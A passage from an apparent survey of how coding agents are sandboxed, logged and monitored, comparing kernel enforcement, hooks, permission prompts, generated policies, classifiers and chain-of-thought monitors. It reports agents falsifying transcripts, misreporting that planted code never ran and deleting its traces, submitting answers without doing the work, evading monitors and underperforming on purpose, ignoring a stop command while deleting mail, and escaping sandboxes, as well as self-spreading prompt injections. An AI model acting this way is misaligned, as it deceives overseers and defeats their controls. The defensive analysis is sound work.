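Another way to narrow the semantic gap is to translate instructions into system events before the agent acts. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for coding agents. Of 1,361 rules in these files, 29 percent concerned a single operation, such as a command the agent must never run. Another 16 percent depended on the order of events or the movement of data, such as a rule to run the tests before every commit.

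ActPlane has the agent translate such rules into a simple formal language, because the agent can find out which command runs the tests in a particular project. The kernel enforces the translated rules using labels on processes, files and connections. For example, a rule can block network connections from any process that has read a password file or received data from a process that has.

In the failing-test example, this rule would stop the credentials from reaching the stranger even if one program read them and another tried to send them. If the test needs the credentials to log in to a remote database, the programmer has to add an exception for the database's address, and the semantic gap remains for connections to that address.

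An agent misled by a planted comment could write weak rules, so ActPlane lets the user or operator load rules before the agent starts. The agent can add to these rules but not loosen them. Rules that the agent writes for itself protect mainly against its own mistakes. ActPlane slowed agents' tasks by 1.9 percent and Linux kernel builds by up to 8.4 percent.

### What hooks add to a kernel record

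Harness logs and hooks capture the model's request directly, so it doesn't have to be guessed. A hook here is a program that the harness runs at a set point, such as before each shell command, and it receives a description of what the agent is about to do. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used hooks to audit Cursor on its employees' computers. In the two months after a rollout in May, the hooks recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines.

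Each record includes the user, session, model, tool, command and file. This made it possible to distinguish agents' commands from developers' own, which ordinary security tools could not do because both ran under the same account. The hooks also recorded which tool servers agents contacted, whereas a kernel trace would typically have shown only network connections. Elastic found more than 300 such servers, 86 percent of which had only one or two users.

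The records help separate unusual behaviour from routine. Agents often read credential files because connection settings are stored there. In Elastic's example, a machine normally has about four such reads a day. Twenty reads in an hour, outside the agent's current project, would deserve attention.

But hooks, like other harness logs, can miss what a script does once it is running. Elastic also left out prompts, responses and file contents to protect employees' privacy, so its records do not show why the agent acted. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks and, on macOS, edit the log before it leaves the machine.

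Elastic set the hooks to approve every action. By default, Cursor also continues if a hook crashes, so a fault leaves a gap in the record without stopping anyone's work. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning sign when an active machine sends no hook data. The cause can be harmless, because Cursor loads its hooks only when it starts. Elastic's rollout at first appeared complete on machines that were sending no data because nobody had restarted Cursor.

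Combining hooks with a kernel trace links events to their causes better than timing alone. A hook supplies the exact command and session, and the trace shows which processes the command started. Wong and Chen suggest passing an identifier from the agent to its tools and processes, which would replace the search for a matching command but would require support from every harness and tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that each tool call identify the session and the reasoning step in which the model chose it. An operator could then notice a call labelled with a step that never authorised it.

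### When the records disagree

Since hooks and kernel tracers observe the same command from different places, a disagreement can reveal something that neither record shows alone:

| Hook or harness log | Kernel trace | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One command | That command and many other programs | An ordinary build, or a script that does more than its name suggests |
| One command | A different command | A harmless wrapper around the command, or a false log entry |
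| No entry | Programs started by the harness | Routine work by the harness, a hook that has not loaded, or one that somebody removed |
| A file read | No opened file | An event that the tracer lost, or a read on another computer |
| A request with no result | A completed operation | A harness that crashed before it saved the result |

The second row covers the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified. A kernel trace outside the agents' control would have contained the command that actually ran. The last row also matters for ordinary reliability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that creates a support ticket just before the program running it fails. The transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the request, so an agent that relies on that transcript could create the ticket again. The kernel trace would show at most a connection to the ticket service, so the operator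 has to check the service's own records.

An agent's final report to the user can be wrong even if the harness log is accurate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats an agent's plan, its report and its log of tool calls as three records and measures how much they differ. The model writes both the plan and the report, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the agent did what they describe.

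*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compares agents' reports with independent file-system logs. The researchers placed a file in the project that a program would load instead of the intended module. The agent ran the planted code in 62 trials. It expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them but mentioned the security problem in its final report in only 13. One agent claimed that the file had never run, while the logs showed 19 executions. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the planted code left, so an inspection of the finished project would have missed what happened.

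The logs show whether the code ran, but not whether the agent that denied it was hiding the fact or had failed to notice. The user needs the transcript to investigate that.

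## What strict policies cost the agent's work

A programmer who sandboxes her agent has to decide what it may do before it chooses its steps. In the failing-test example, the repair may turn out to need a newer version of a library. If her network policy leaves out the server that hosts the library, the repair fails or takes longer. She could permit every download site in advance, but that would also give the agent many places to send her credentials if it follows the planted comment.

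An operator can use a fixed profile, which applies the same limits to every task, or have a model generate a policy for each tool or task. The operator can also rely on permission prompts, which postpone the decision until the agent requests something.

### Fixed profiles and permission prompts

A fixed profile takes little work to set up but seldom fits a task exactly. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox without network access over very detailed allowlists. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability.

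Permission prompts could be more exact, since the user sees each command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of them. Most of these requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But Anthropic adds that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, which it calls approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites similar findings about repeated warnings, mostly from outside software development.

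Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information.

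Many tools let a tired user choose "always allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may only reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. To limit the damage, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a standing permission to leave the sandbox cover only the exact command the user approved, and that the harness store the permission where the model cannot write.

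A sandbox can reduce permission prompts because commands inside it need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84 percent fewer prompts in the company's internal use but doesn't describe how the company measured this. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both are vendors' figures for their own products, and they count different things, so they don't show which sandbox interrupts users less.

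Reducing the number of approval prompts also doesn't make the agent safer by itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. The remaining prompts matter more because they are usually requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

### Generated policies

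*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) generated policies for 296 popular MCP servers. A model read each server's code and documentation and drafted five lists of the capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. A second model merged the drafts.

The reported accuracy of 80.9 percent is based on verdicts from the developers of 21 projects. Policies were sent to 96 projects, and 74 percent did not respond. Seventeen accepted the policy, four rejected it and four were still discussing it.

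Two of the researchers also wrote policies by hand for 48 servers. The generated policies agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 individual capabilities, about 96 percent, but only 28 of the 48 policies matched completely. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated policy lacked a capability that the handwritten one included, an error that blocks legitimate work but grants no extra access.

These policies are also broad. They record that a server reads files but not which directory it may read. The user chooses the directory in a permission prompt when the server runs, and that choice is the most difficult part of the decision.

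In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tried to predict which permissions each task needed. The test used 100 tasks from an invented company and 15 possible permissions. A small model trained for the purpose left out a necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 left one out in 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent.

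Noyan then varied how confident the models had to be before they granted a permission. At Haiku's strictest setting, 22 percent of tasks lacked a permission they needed. At its loosest setting, 10 percent did, but the risk-weighted total of unnecessary permissions was more than four times as high. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks without a permission they need and have a precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks need. No setting of either model met both conditions.

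Real tasks may be harder to predict than these, because the first request often omits what the work will require. For example, a user may ask an agent to repair a failing test without mentioning that the test logs in to a database.

Models also make mistakes when they turn a stated rule into code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model writing policies in one step left out the ownership condition in 60 percent of the policies that needed one. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" can become a rule for every nurse. Such a policy still passes a syntax check, so somebody has to test what it permits.

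A judge has more information if it waits until the agent proposes an action. *SkillScope* (2026), which examines packaged instructions and scripts for agents, identified 93.1 percent of the actions that exceeded what a task needed. Of the actions it flagged, 93.5 percent were excessive. It does not replace a sandbox because it missed some excessive actions.

### Boundary-Bench

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what restrictions cost agents. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds security policies to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and configuring servers. They tested 12 models, each paired with one harness, and ran every task three times at three levels:

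- With no restrictions, the agent ran as administrator with open network access and a writable disk.
- At the ordinary-user level, it lost administrator rights, but network and file access stayed open.
- At the strictest level, it could also reach only 205 domains, write only to the workspace and a few temporary and cache directories, and gain no extra privileges through other programs.

Linux enforced the restrictions, and the researchers checked them before each run. They did not tell the agent about the restrictions, so it saw them only as ordinary errors, such as a refused web request or a read-only disk.

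Every pair succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy:

| Model and harness | Success, no restrictions | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest policy | Change in mean cost, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16.0% |
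| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
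| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% |

Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest loss, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. Grok 4.5 also had by far the largest increase in cost. The study gives no confidence intervals for these losses, and with three trials per task, small differences between models mean little. Claude Fable 5's results partly reflect Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters redirected 29.9 percent of its requests to that model.

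Most of the loss appeared when the agent lost administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success fell from 73.7 percent to 61.4 percent at the ordinary-user level and 59.4 percent at the strictest level. The two-point difference between those levels understates the effect that the network and file limits would have on their own, because many tasks that need administrator rights would also fail on a read-only disk. The strictest level also adds several restrictions at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of each one.

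A programmer who runs a coding agent from her own account probably already accepts much of this loss, because the agent isn't an administrator there either. Her computer probably also has the tools her project needs, whereas many of the benchmark's tasks involve installing tools.

Even the strictest policy leaves openings for an attack like the planted comment. It doesn't restrict reading, and its list of allowed domains includes GitHub, where an agent could post stolen credentials. The study therefore doesn't show how much denying reads or restricting requests by method and path would hinder the agent's work. Davidovich and colleagues also didn't test whether their policies prevent attacks. Their company, Accomplish AI, paid for the study.

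### Impossible tasks and over-specific graders

Some of the measured loss comes from tasks that no agent could complete under the policy. At the strictest level, the benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy, so 82 tasks remained solvable. The policy ruled out the other seven. Six required changes in directories that the policy made read-only, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not a permitted domain.

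On the 82 solvable tasks, the loss in success was smaller, between 2.4 and 13.5 points. On tasks where the original solution still worked, average success barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, and costs rose to about 2.6 times their unrestricted level. An organisation could therefore test a policy before introducing it by rerunning scripts that are known to work and checking which ones fail.

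Flaws in the graders also made the loss look larger than it was. Five graders checked for a tool only in a conventional location that an ordinary user cannot write to, although the task required only a working tool. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in the workspace, which the grader did not check, and every trial failed at the strictest level. After the researchers broadened the check, 80.6 percent passed. The pass rate on a second task rose from zero to 19.4 percent, and the rates on the other three did not change.

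The success rates in the table use the original graders. The two corrections add 36 passes among the 3,204 trials at the strictest level, which raises the success rate by about one percentage point, so they explain little of the average loss.

A similar-looking failure in one of the unchanged tasks was real. The task required installing a statistics package so that other programs could use it. Agents installed the package and nearly always calculated the right results, but left it where only their own script could find it.

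### What agents did when refused

Agents rarely gave up, even under the strictest policy. On the 82 solvable tasks, that policy raised the share of runs that stopped early only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, but it raised timeouts from 12.0 to 16.4 percent and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Successful runs also used 26 percent more tokens than unrestricted successful runs of the same task by the same pair.

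At the strictest level, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records contained at least one refusal. About nine in ten refusals concerned the network. Trials with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, and by approximate matching, 62 percent of network refusals were for a destination that the policy had already blocked in that trial. Package installers retry automatically, so these repeats don't show how often the model itself retried.

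Workarounds were often expensive. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy, and the median cost roughly tripled on both. After reading all 200 transcripts, they attributed 97 percent of the added cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Success stayed at 84 percent on one task but fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

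An agent that is refused an action may also submit an answer without doing the work. One of the seven impossible tasks required counting the tokens in a dataset that the agent could not download. In 13 trials, the agent submitted the expected number, and the grader accepted it. In the transcript that Davidovich and colleagues describe, the agent had not downloaded or counted anything. It may have memorised the number in training, but the transcript doesn't show whether it did.

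### The harness comparison

Davidovich and colleagues also swapped harnesses between the two models whose costs rose the least and the most. Both models did worse with the other's harness, even without restrictions. Under the strictest policy, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 53.9 percent of tasks with Codex and 25.5 percent with Grok Build. Grok 4.5 solved 74.9 percent with Grok Build and 62.9 percent with Codex.

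Grok 4.5 remained the more expensive model with either harness, at about 122 to 123 dollars for all 89 tasks under the strictest policy. Its cost rose by 167 percent with Grok Build but by only about 100 percent with Codex, mainly because it already cost more with Codex. Luna's cost with Grok Build fell under the strictest policy, though it also solved few tasks. Because the comparison covered only two models, the other ten results apply only to the combination of model and harness, either of which could be responsible.

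### Telling the agent about its limits

Boundary-Bench agents had to discover the policy through errors, so some of their attempts might have been avoidable. In one task, most trials began by requesting a package from a blocked site. Agents then tried other sites until they found the package on a permitted one. A list of permitted domains in the prompt could have shortened the search and let agents report at the start that a task conflicted with the policy.

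However, the study had no runs in which agents knew the policy, so it cannot show how much knowing it would help. The only hint in its records is that agents often retried blocked network requests but did not retry after errors that looked final, such as a read-only disk. Automatic retries by installers could explain part of this difference.

Current advice on refusals also goes beyond the evidence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends a message that says who or what refused the action, confirms that the action did not happen and, for strict rules, forbids workarounds. But it lists whether models will retry a refused action in another form as an open question. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the user choose whether a refused agent should request permission or suggest a way to work without it. Claude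 Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model, gives the agent the reason for a refusal and tells it not to work around it. Anthropic still stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and leaves the decision to the user.

When a user refuses an action, their reason affects whether they would welcome an alternative. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an alternative is often useful if it avoids sensitive information, but can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action. A kernel error such as "permission denied" cannot convey the user's reason, so the harness would have to add it.

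Training might also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority a task needs, which reduced excessive uses by 6.99 percentage points. They conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxing.

The risk of data theft is a weak reason to hide the list of permitted domains from the agent. A misled agent could use the list to choose where to send stolen data, but it could also find the same domains by trying them, and the policy already permits any theft that the list would make possible.

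## Comparison with controls on the model and the prompt

Training a model to use less authority, as Tu and Tu did, is one of several ways to prevent harm before any program makes a system call. In the failing-test example, a developer can train the model to ignore comments like the stranger's, add a warning to the system prompt, scan the comment with a classifier, monitor the model's reasoning or check the tool request.

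Some controls on the model and the prompt cover harm that never appears in a system call, such as dangerous advice. But most depend on a model judging text correctly, and models sometimes misjudge it.

### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. System and developer instructions take priority over the user's, and text from third parties, such as an issue comment, should not change the task. To strengthen this ranking, OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to produce malicious instructions, which the model learns to resist while still completing the legitimate task.

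OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, resisted 99.79 percent of instructions planted in third-party content, up from 96.23 percent, presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99 percent of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The 99.79 percent figure is the relevant one here because the planted comment is third-party content.

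Both figures come from GPT-Red's attacks, which resemble the ones used in training, so a human attacker with a different approach might succeed more often. OpenAI guarded against this problem in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to obtain harmful help from a model) by taking half of the prompts in one set from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. Researchers have broken many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

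Training applies to every tool the agent uses, including the MCP servers that run outside Claude Code's and Codex's sandboxes, and requires no configuration by the user. It can also reduce harm that no attacker caused. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is called evaluation awareness.

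### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest control to write, and it can express purposes that a kernel rule cannot. For instance, the programmer could tell the agent to use her credentials only to log in to the test database, which works if the model follows the instruction.

Nothing enforces an instruction in the prompt if the model doesn't follow it. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting the messages in her inbox. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

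A file sandbox would not have helped Yue either, because the agent needed access to her mail. A mail login without permission to delete would have protected the messages no matter how the model interpreted her instruction.

A prompt can also be wrong about the limits in force. In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the network was open, and the model treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise.

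### Classifiers and over-defence

A classifier is a separate model or program that sorts text or actions into categories, such as safe and unsafe. An input classifier could remove the planted comment before the agent reads it, and an output classifier could block a dangerous answer. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had made the default by August 2026, classifies actions.

That month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 percent of the time. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the attack led Claude Code to run harmful code that the agent had downloaded. In a few runs, the model detected the harmful process and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

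This is one researcher's figure for one attack, and it isn't comparable with Astra's 99.79 percent. Willison later noted that the model never followed a planted instruction, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. The attack does show that a classifier can approve the harmful step and refuse the remedy.

A stricter classifier would stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work. Bug reports are full of instructions, such as "install the older version and run the tests twice". A filter that removed every instruction from the issue tracker would remove a stranger's malicious instructions along with the steps the agent needs to reproduce the failure.

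Li and colleagues tested for this problem in AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark. According to Davidovich and colleagues' summary, defences with low attack success can also show severe over-defence (blocking harmless actions) and make the agent less useful. Attack success rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a defence, because a defence that refused every request would have a rate of zero.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

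Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or request a tool. A monitor can read this text and raise an alert if the model plans something harmful, possibly before the model acts. A kernel trace cannot provide such an early warning because it starts with the first system call.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's system combines several methods, including classifiers on the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it produces text) and automated investigators that examine suspicious cases. OpenAI halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In July, its responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

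These monitors are useful only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

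OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's other evaluations. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks evasion may be possible mostly in tasks that need little reasoning.

The trend still matters for reading the chain of thought as a defence, even though some supporters never considered it secure. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described the method as valuable but "fragile". Kernel tracing does not have this weakness, because a model that leaves the credentials file out of its reasoning still has to make a system call to open it.

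### CaMeL and Progent

The remaining defences treat the model as untrusted and check its actions with ordinary code. CaMeL and Progent, both from 2025, are the main examples. They check tool calls, above the level of the operating system.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to summarise the comments on an issue and mail the summary to a colleague:

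1. A planning model receives only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the comments, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague's address.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the comments and returns a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and its permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with a security policy and refuses the call if they conflict.

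The planted comment can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that opens the credentials file, because the planner never reads the comment and the model that reads it cannot call tools. This guarantee holds even if the comment completely misleads the second model, as long as the interpreter and the policy are correct.

The separation suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. An agent repairing a failing test usually has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next. It cannot adapt if it may plan only from the programmer's request, but letting text from the project change the plan weakens the guarantee. Davidovich and colleagues report that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens and that its success rate fell by several percentage points.

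Progent (Shi et al.) leaves planning to the agent and checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. A rule might let the agent send mail only to the colleague's address. Its developers report that agents remained about as useful as without the checks. The guarantee is narrower than CaMeL's because a call that obeys the rules can still do harm. If the rule covers only the recipient, the agent could mail the credentials to the colleague.

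Each result covers one set of rules, so neither shows how much a stricter policy would reduce performance. Boundary-Bench varied the policy but restricted the operating system instead of the tool calls.

Later systems make similar checks in other places. *Agent-Sentry* examines where the values in a tool request came from, ceLLMate checks web requests, and ActPlane enforces data-flow rules in the kernel. Enforcement in the kernel is useful because a tool-call check can approve a command such as `python3 build.py` without covering what the script does. Wang and Zheng point out that designs which separate private data from untrusted text need a layer beneath them to enforce the separation, and they propose Sandlock's stages for this.

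Checking the text of a command is also unreliable. Snowflake's Cortex agent treated some commands as safe to run without approval, and an instruction planted in a README file led it to run an attacker's program inside one of those commands. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison distrusts lists of safe commands in general and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, which means that protection depends on the sandbox.

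A sandbox can be too coarse to enforce limits that a tool-call check can enforce exactly. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. The coalition recommends also tying each action to a person, a resource and a condition. A kernel rule cannot do this for reservations on a remote server, but the server or a check on the tool's arguments can.

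### One failure in a hundred

A defence that works 99 percent of the time may sound reliable, but an agent can meet many attacks. If each attempt is independent and has probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. OpenAI applies the same standard in some of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts. The formula gives these results for the resistance rates above:

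| Attacks resisted | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.23% | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.79% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The improvement from 96.23 to 99.79 percent therefore matters a lot to a programmer whose agent meets ten planted comments a year, but much less to a company whose agents meet thousands.

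These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose one malicious text in 100 always misleads the model and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and repeats it has a 1 percent chance of succeeding every time and a 99 percent chance of never succeeding. An attacker who tries 100 different texts, chosen at random, again has about a 63 percent chance that at least one works, and can reuse a working text on every agent with the same model.

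The calculation also applies to a model's own errors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent that works for a day may make hundreds of tool requests, any of which could be a mistake.

A correctly enforced denial does not weaken under repeated attempts in this way. If a sandbox denies access to the credentials file, the kernel refuses the thousandth attempt for the same reason as the first. Repetition helps only if the agent uses it to look for another way in, such as a flaw in the kernel or a copy of the file in a directory that the policy permits. Either would be a failure of the sandbox or the policy, and an agent that finds one can usually exploit it repeatedly.

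A sandbox does not protect against harmful actions that its policy permits. If the policy lets the agent send mail to anyone, the sandbox blocks none of its harmful messages, so training that prevents 99 percent of them is far better in this case.

Anthropic describes the risk of deploying an agent in terms of how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because agents have more abilities and more access. A sandbox mainly limits the damage, so it addresses a different part of the risk from controls on the model and the prompt.

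### When failure rates multiply

Using both training and a classifier should be safer than using either alone. How much safer depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. For two layers A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose 1 percent of attacks get past the model's training and 5 percent get past the classifier. If the failures are independent, 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of attacks get past both, or one in 2,000. If the classifier instead misses half of the attacks that get past training, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 get past both, or one in 200, even though each layer's overall failure rate is unchanged.

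Such overlap is likely if the agent and the classifier are similar models that read the same text, because a false claim in the comment could mislead both. Withholding outside text from the classifier would reduce the overlap, as with AgentSight's judging model.

A sandbox and a trained model share fewer weaknesses, because the kernel does not interpret the comment that can mislead the model. Anthropic's alignment researchers had this kind of separation in mind in 2025 when they set out a plan to build many "largely-independent lines of defense".

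When controls on the model and the prompt fail, the sandbox can become more likely to fail too. An agent that ignores its instructions to reach a goal may also search for a way out of the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The chance of an escape is then much higher than a test with well-behaved agents would suggest. Harness designers can also connect the layers, as in Claude Code's permission modes where a classifier decides whether a blocked command may run outside the sandbox.

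### Five kinds of harm

The layers protect against different actions, as five examples show. The table assumes a sandbox that denies the forbidden file, permits mail and lets the agent write to the project:

| Harm | Training and system prompt | Classifiers and reasoning monitors | Tool-call and data-flow checks | Sandbox | Kernel trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a forbidden file | Usually prevent it | May detect the plan or the command | Refuse a request that names the file, but may miss a script that opens it | Refuses it | Records the attempt, with a suitable hook |
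| Misusing a permitted mail account | Usually prevent it | May detect a suspicious message | Can restrict recipients or the data in a message | Permits it | Records a connection, but normally not the message |
| Writing a subtly harmful code change | Help if the model recognises the harm and avoids it | May miss it | Permit an ordinary edit | Permits it, but can hold the change for review | Records which file changed |
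| Giving dangerous advice in text | Main protection | Can block the answer | Do not apply, because there is no tool call | Does not apply | Shows nothing distinctive |
| Exploiting a kernel fault | May prevent the attempt | May detect the attempt | May miss it inside an approved program | Fails if the agent can reach the fault | May record early steps, but an intruder could then disable it |

The sandbox is clearly the right control only for the forbidden file. The harmful code change is the hardest to prevent, because it uses the same tools, files and system calls as a correct one. Tests and human review are often the best protection against it, but both can miss a subtle fault.

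OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges a related risk, that the agent could alter development tools in the project and the user's editor could later run them. OpenAI relies on training to help the model use its permitted access as the user intends. A stricter policy could protect those tools but would prevent the agent from installing or updating them.

A sandbox cannot stop an agent from giving dangerous advice, because the advice travels through the same permitted connection as a harmless answer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system controls against planted instructions, but it excludes inaccurate or manipulated output and leaves that to users. This is reasonable for a programmer who can test the agent's suggestions, but less so for someone who asks about a medicine and cannot judge the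 answer.

### Whether containment can be enough

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Security researchers disagree about whether any sandbox can contain such agents.

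In a September post that Willison quotes, Green argues that OpenAI's agents had the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. The agents left messages in Artifactory that influenced other agents, and personal agents could pass on instructions in the same way through email or shared documents. OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

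This is a serious objection to isolating agents one at a time, because the instructions could spread through mail that every sandbox permits, even if each sandbox enforces its rules perfectly.

The operator can restrict shared channels too. Agents that only install packages don't need to write to a common cache, so the operator can make it read-only or give each agent its own. Email is harder to restrict because its purpose is to carry text between people, but limits on recipients can still slow a worm. If a hijacked agent writes to *n* others and each follows the instructions with probability *p*, it takes over *np* new agents on average. An outbreak normally dies out if *np* stays below 1.

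At Astra's failure rate of 0.21 percent, a hijacked agent would have to write to about 476 others to reach that threshold. But if an attacker found a text that worked on half of all agents, two recipients would be enough. Containment reduces *n* and training reduces *p*, so this reply depends on both.

Others think the escapes in 2026 mostly show bad engineering. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they expected OpenAI's sandboxes to be more secure. Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew of the danger and failed to take basic precautions.

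The chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, makes a similar case in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The article rates how firmly a sandbox enforces each limit on a scale from 0 to 4. A rule that the program can ignore scores 1, a software rule that an operator could reconfigure scores 2, and an irreversible kernel rule scores 3. Removing the resource from the sandbox altogether, for instance by giving it no network device, scores 4. The article gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2 but notes that there was too little public information to score most of the environment.

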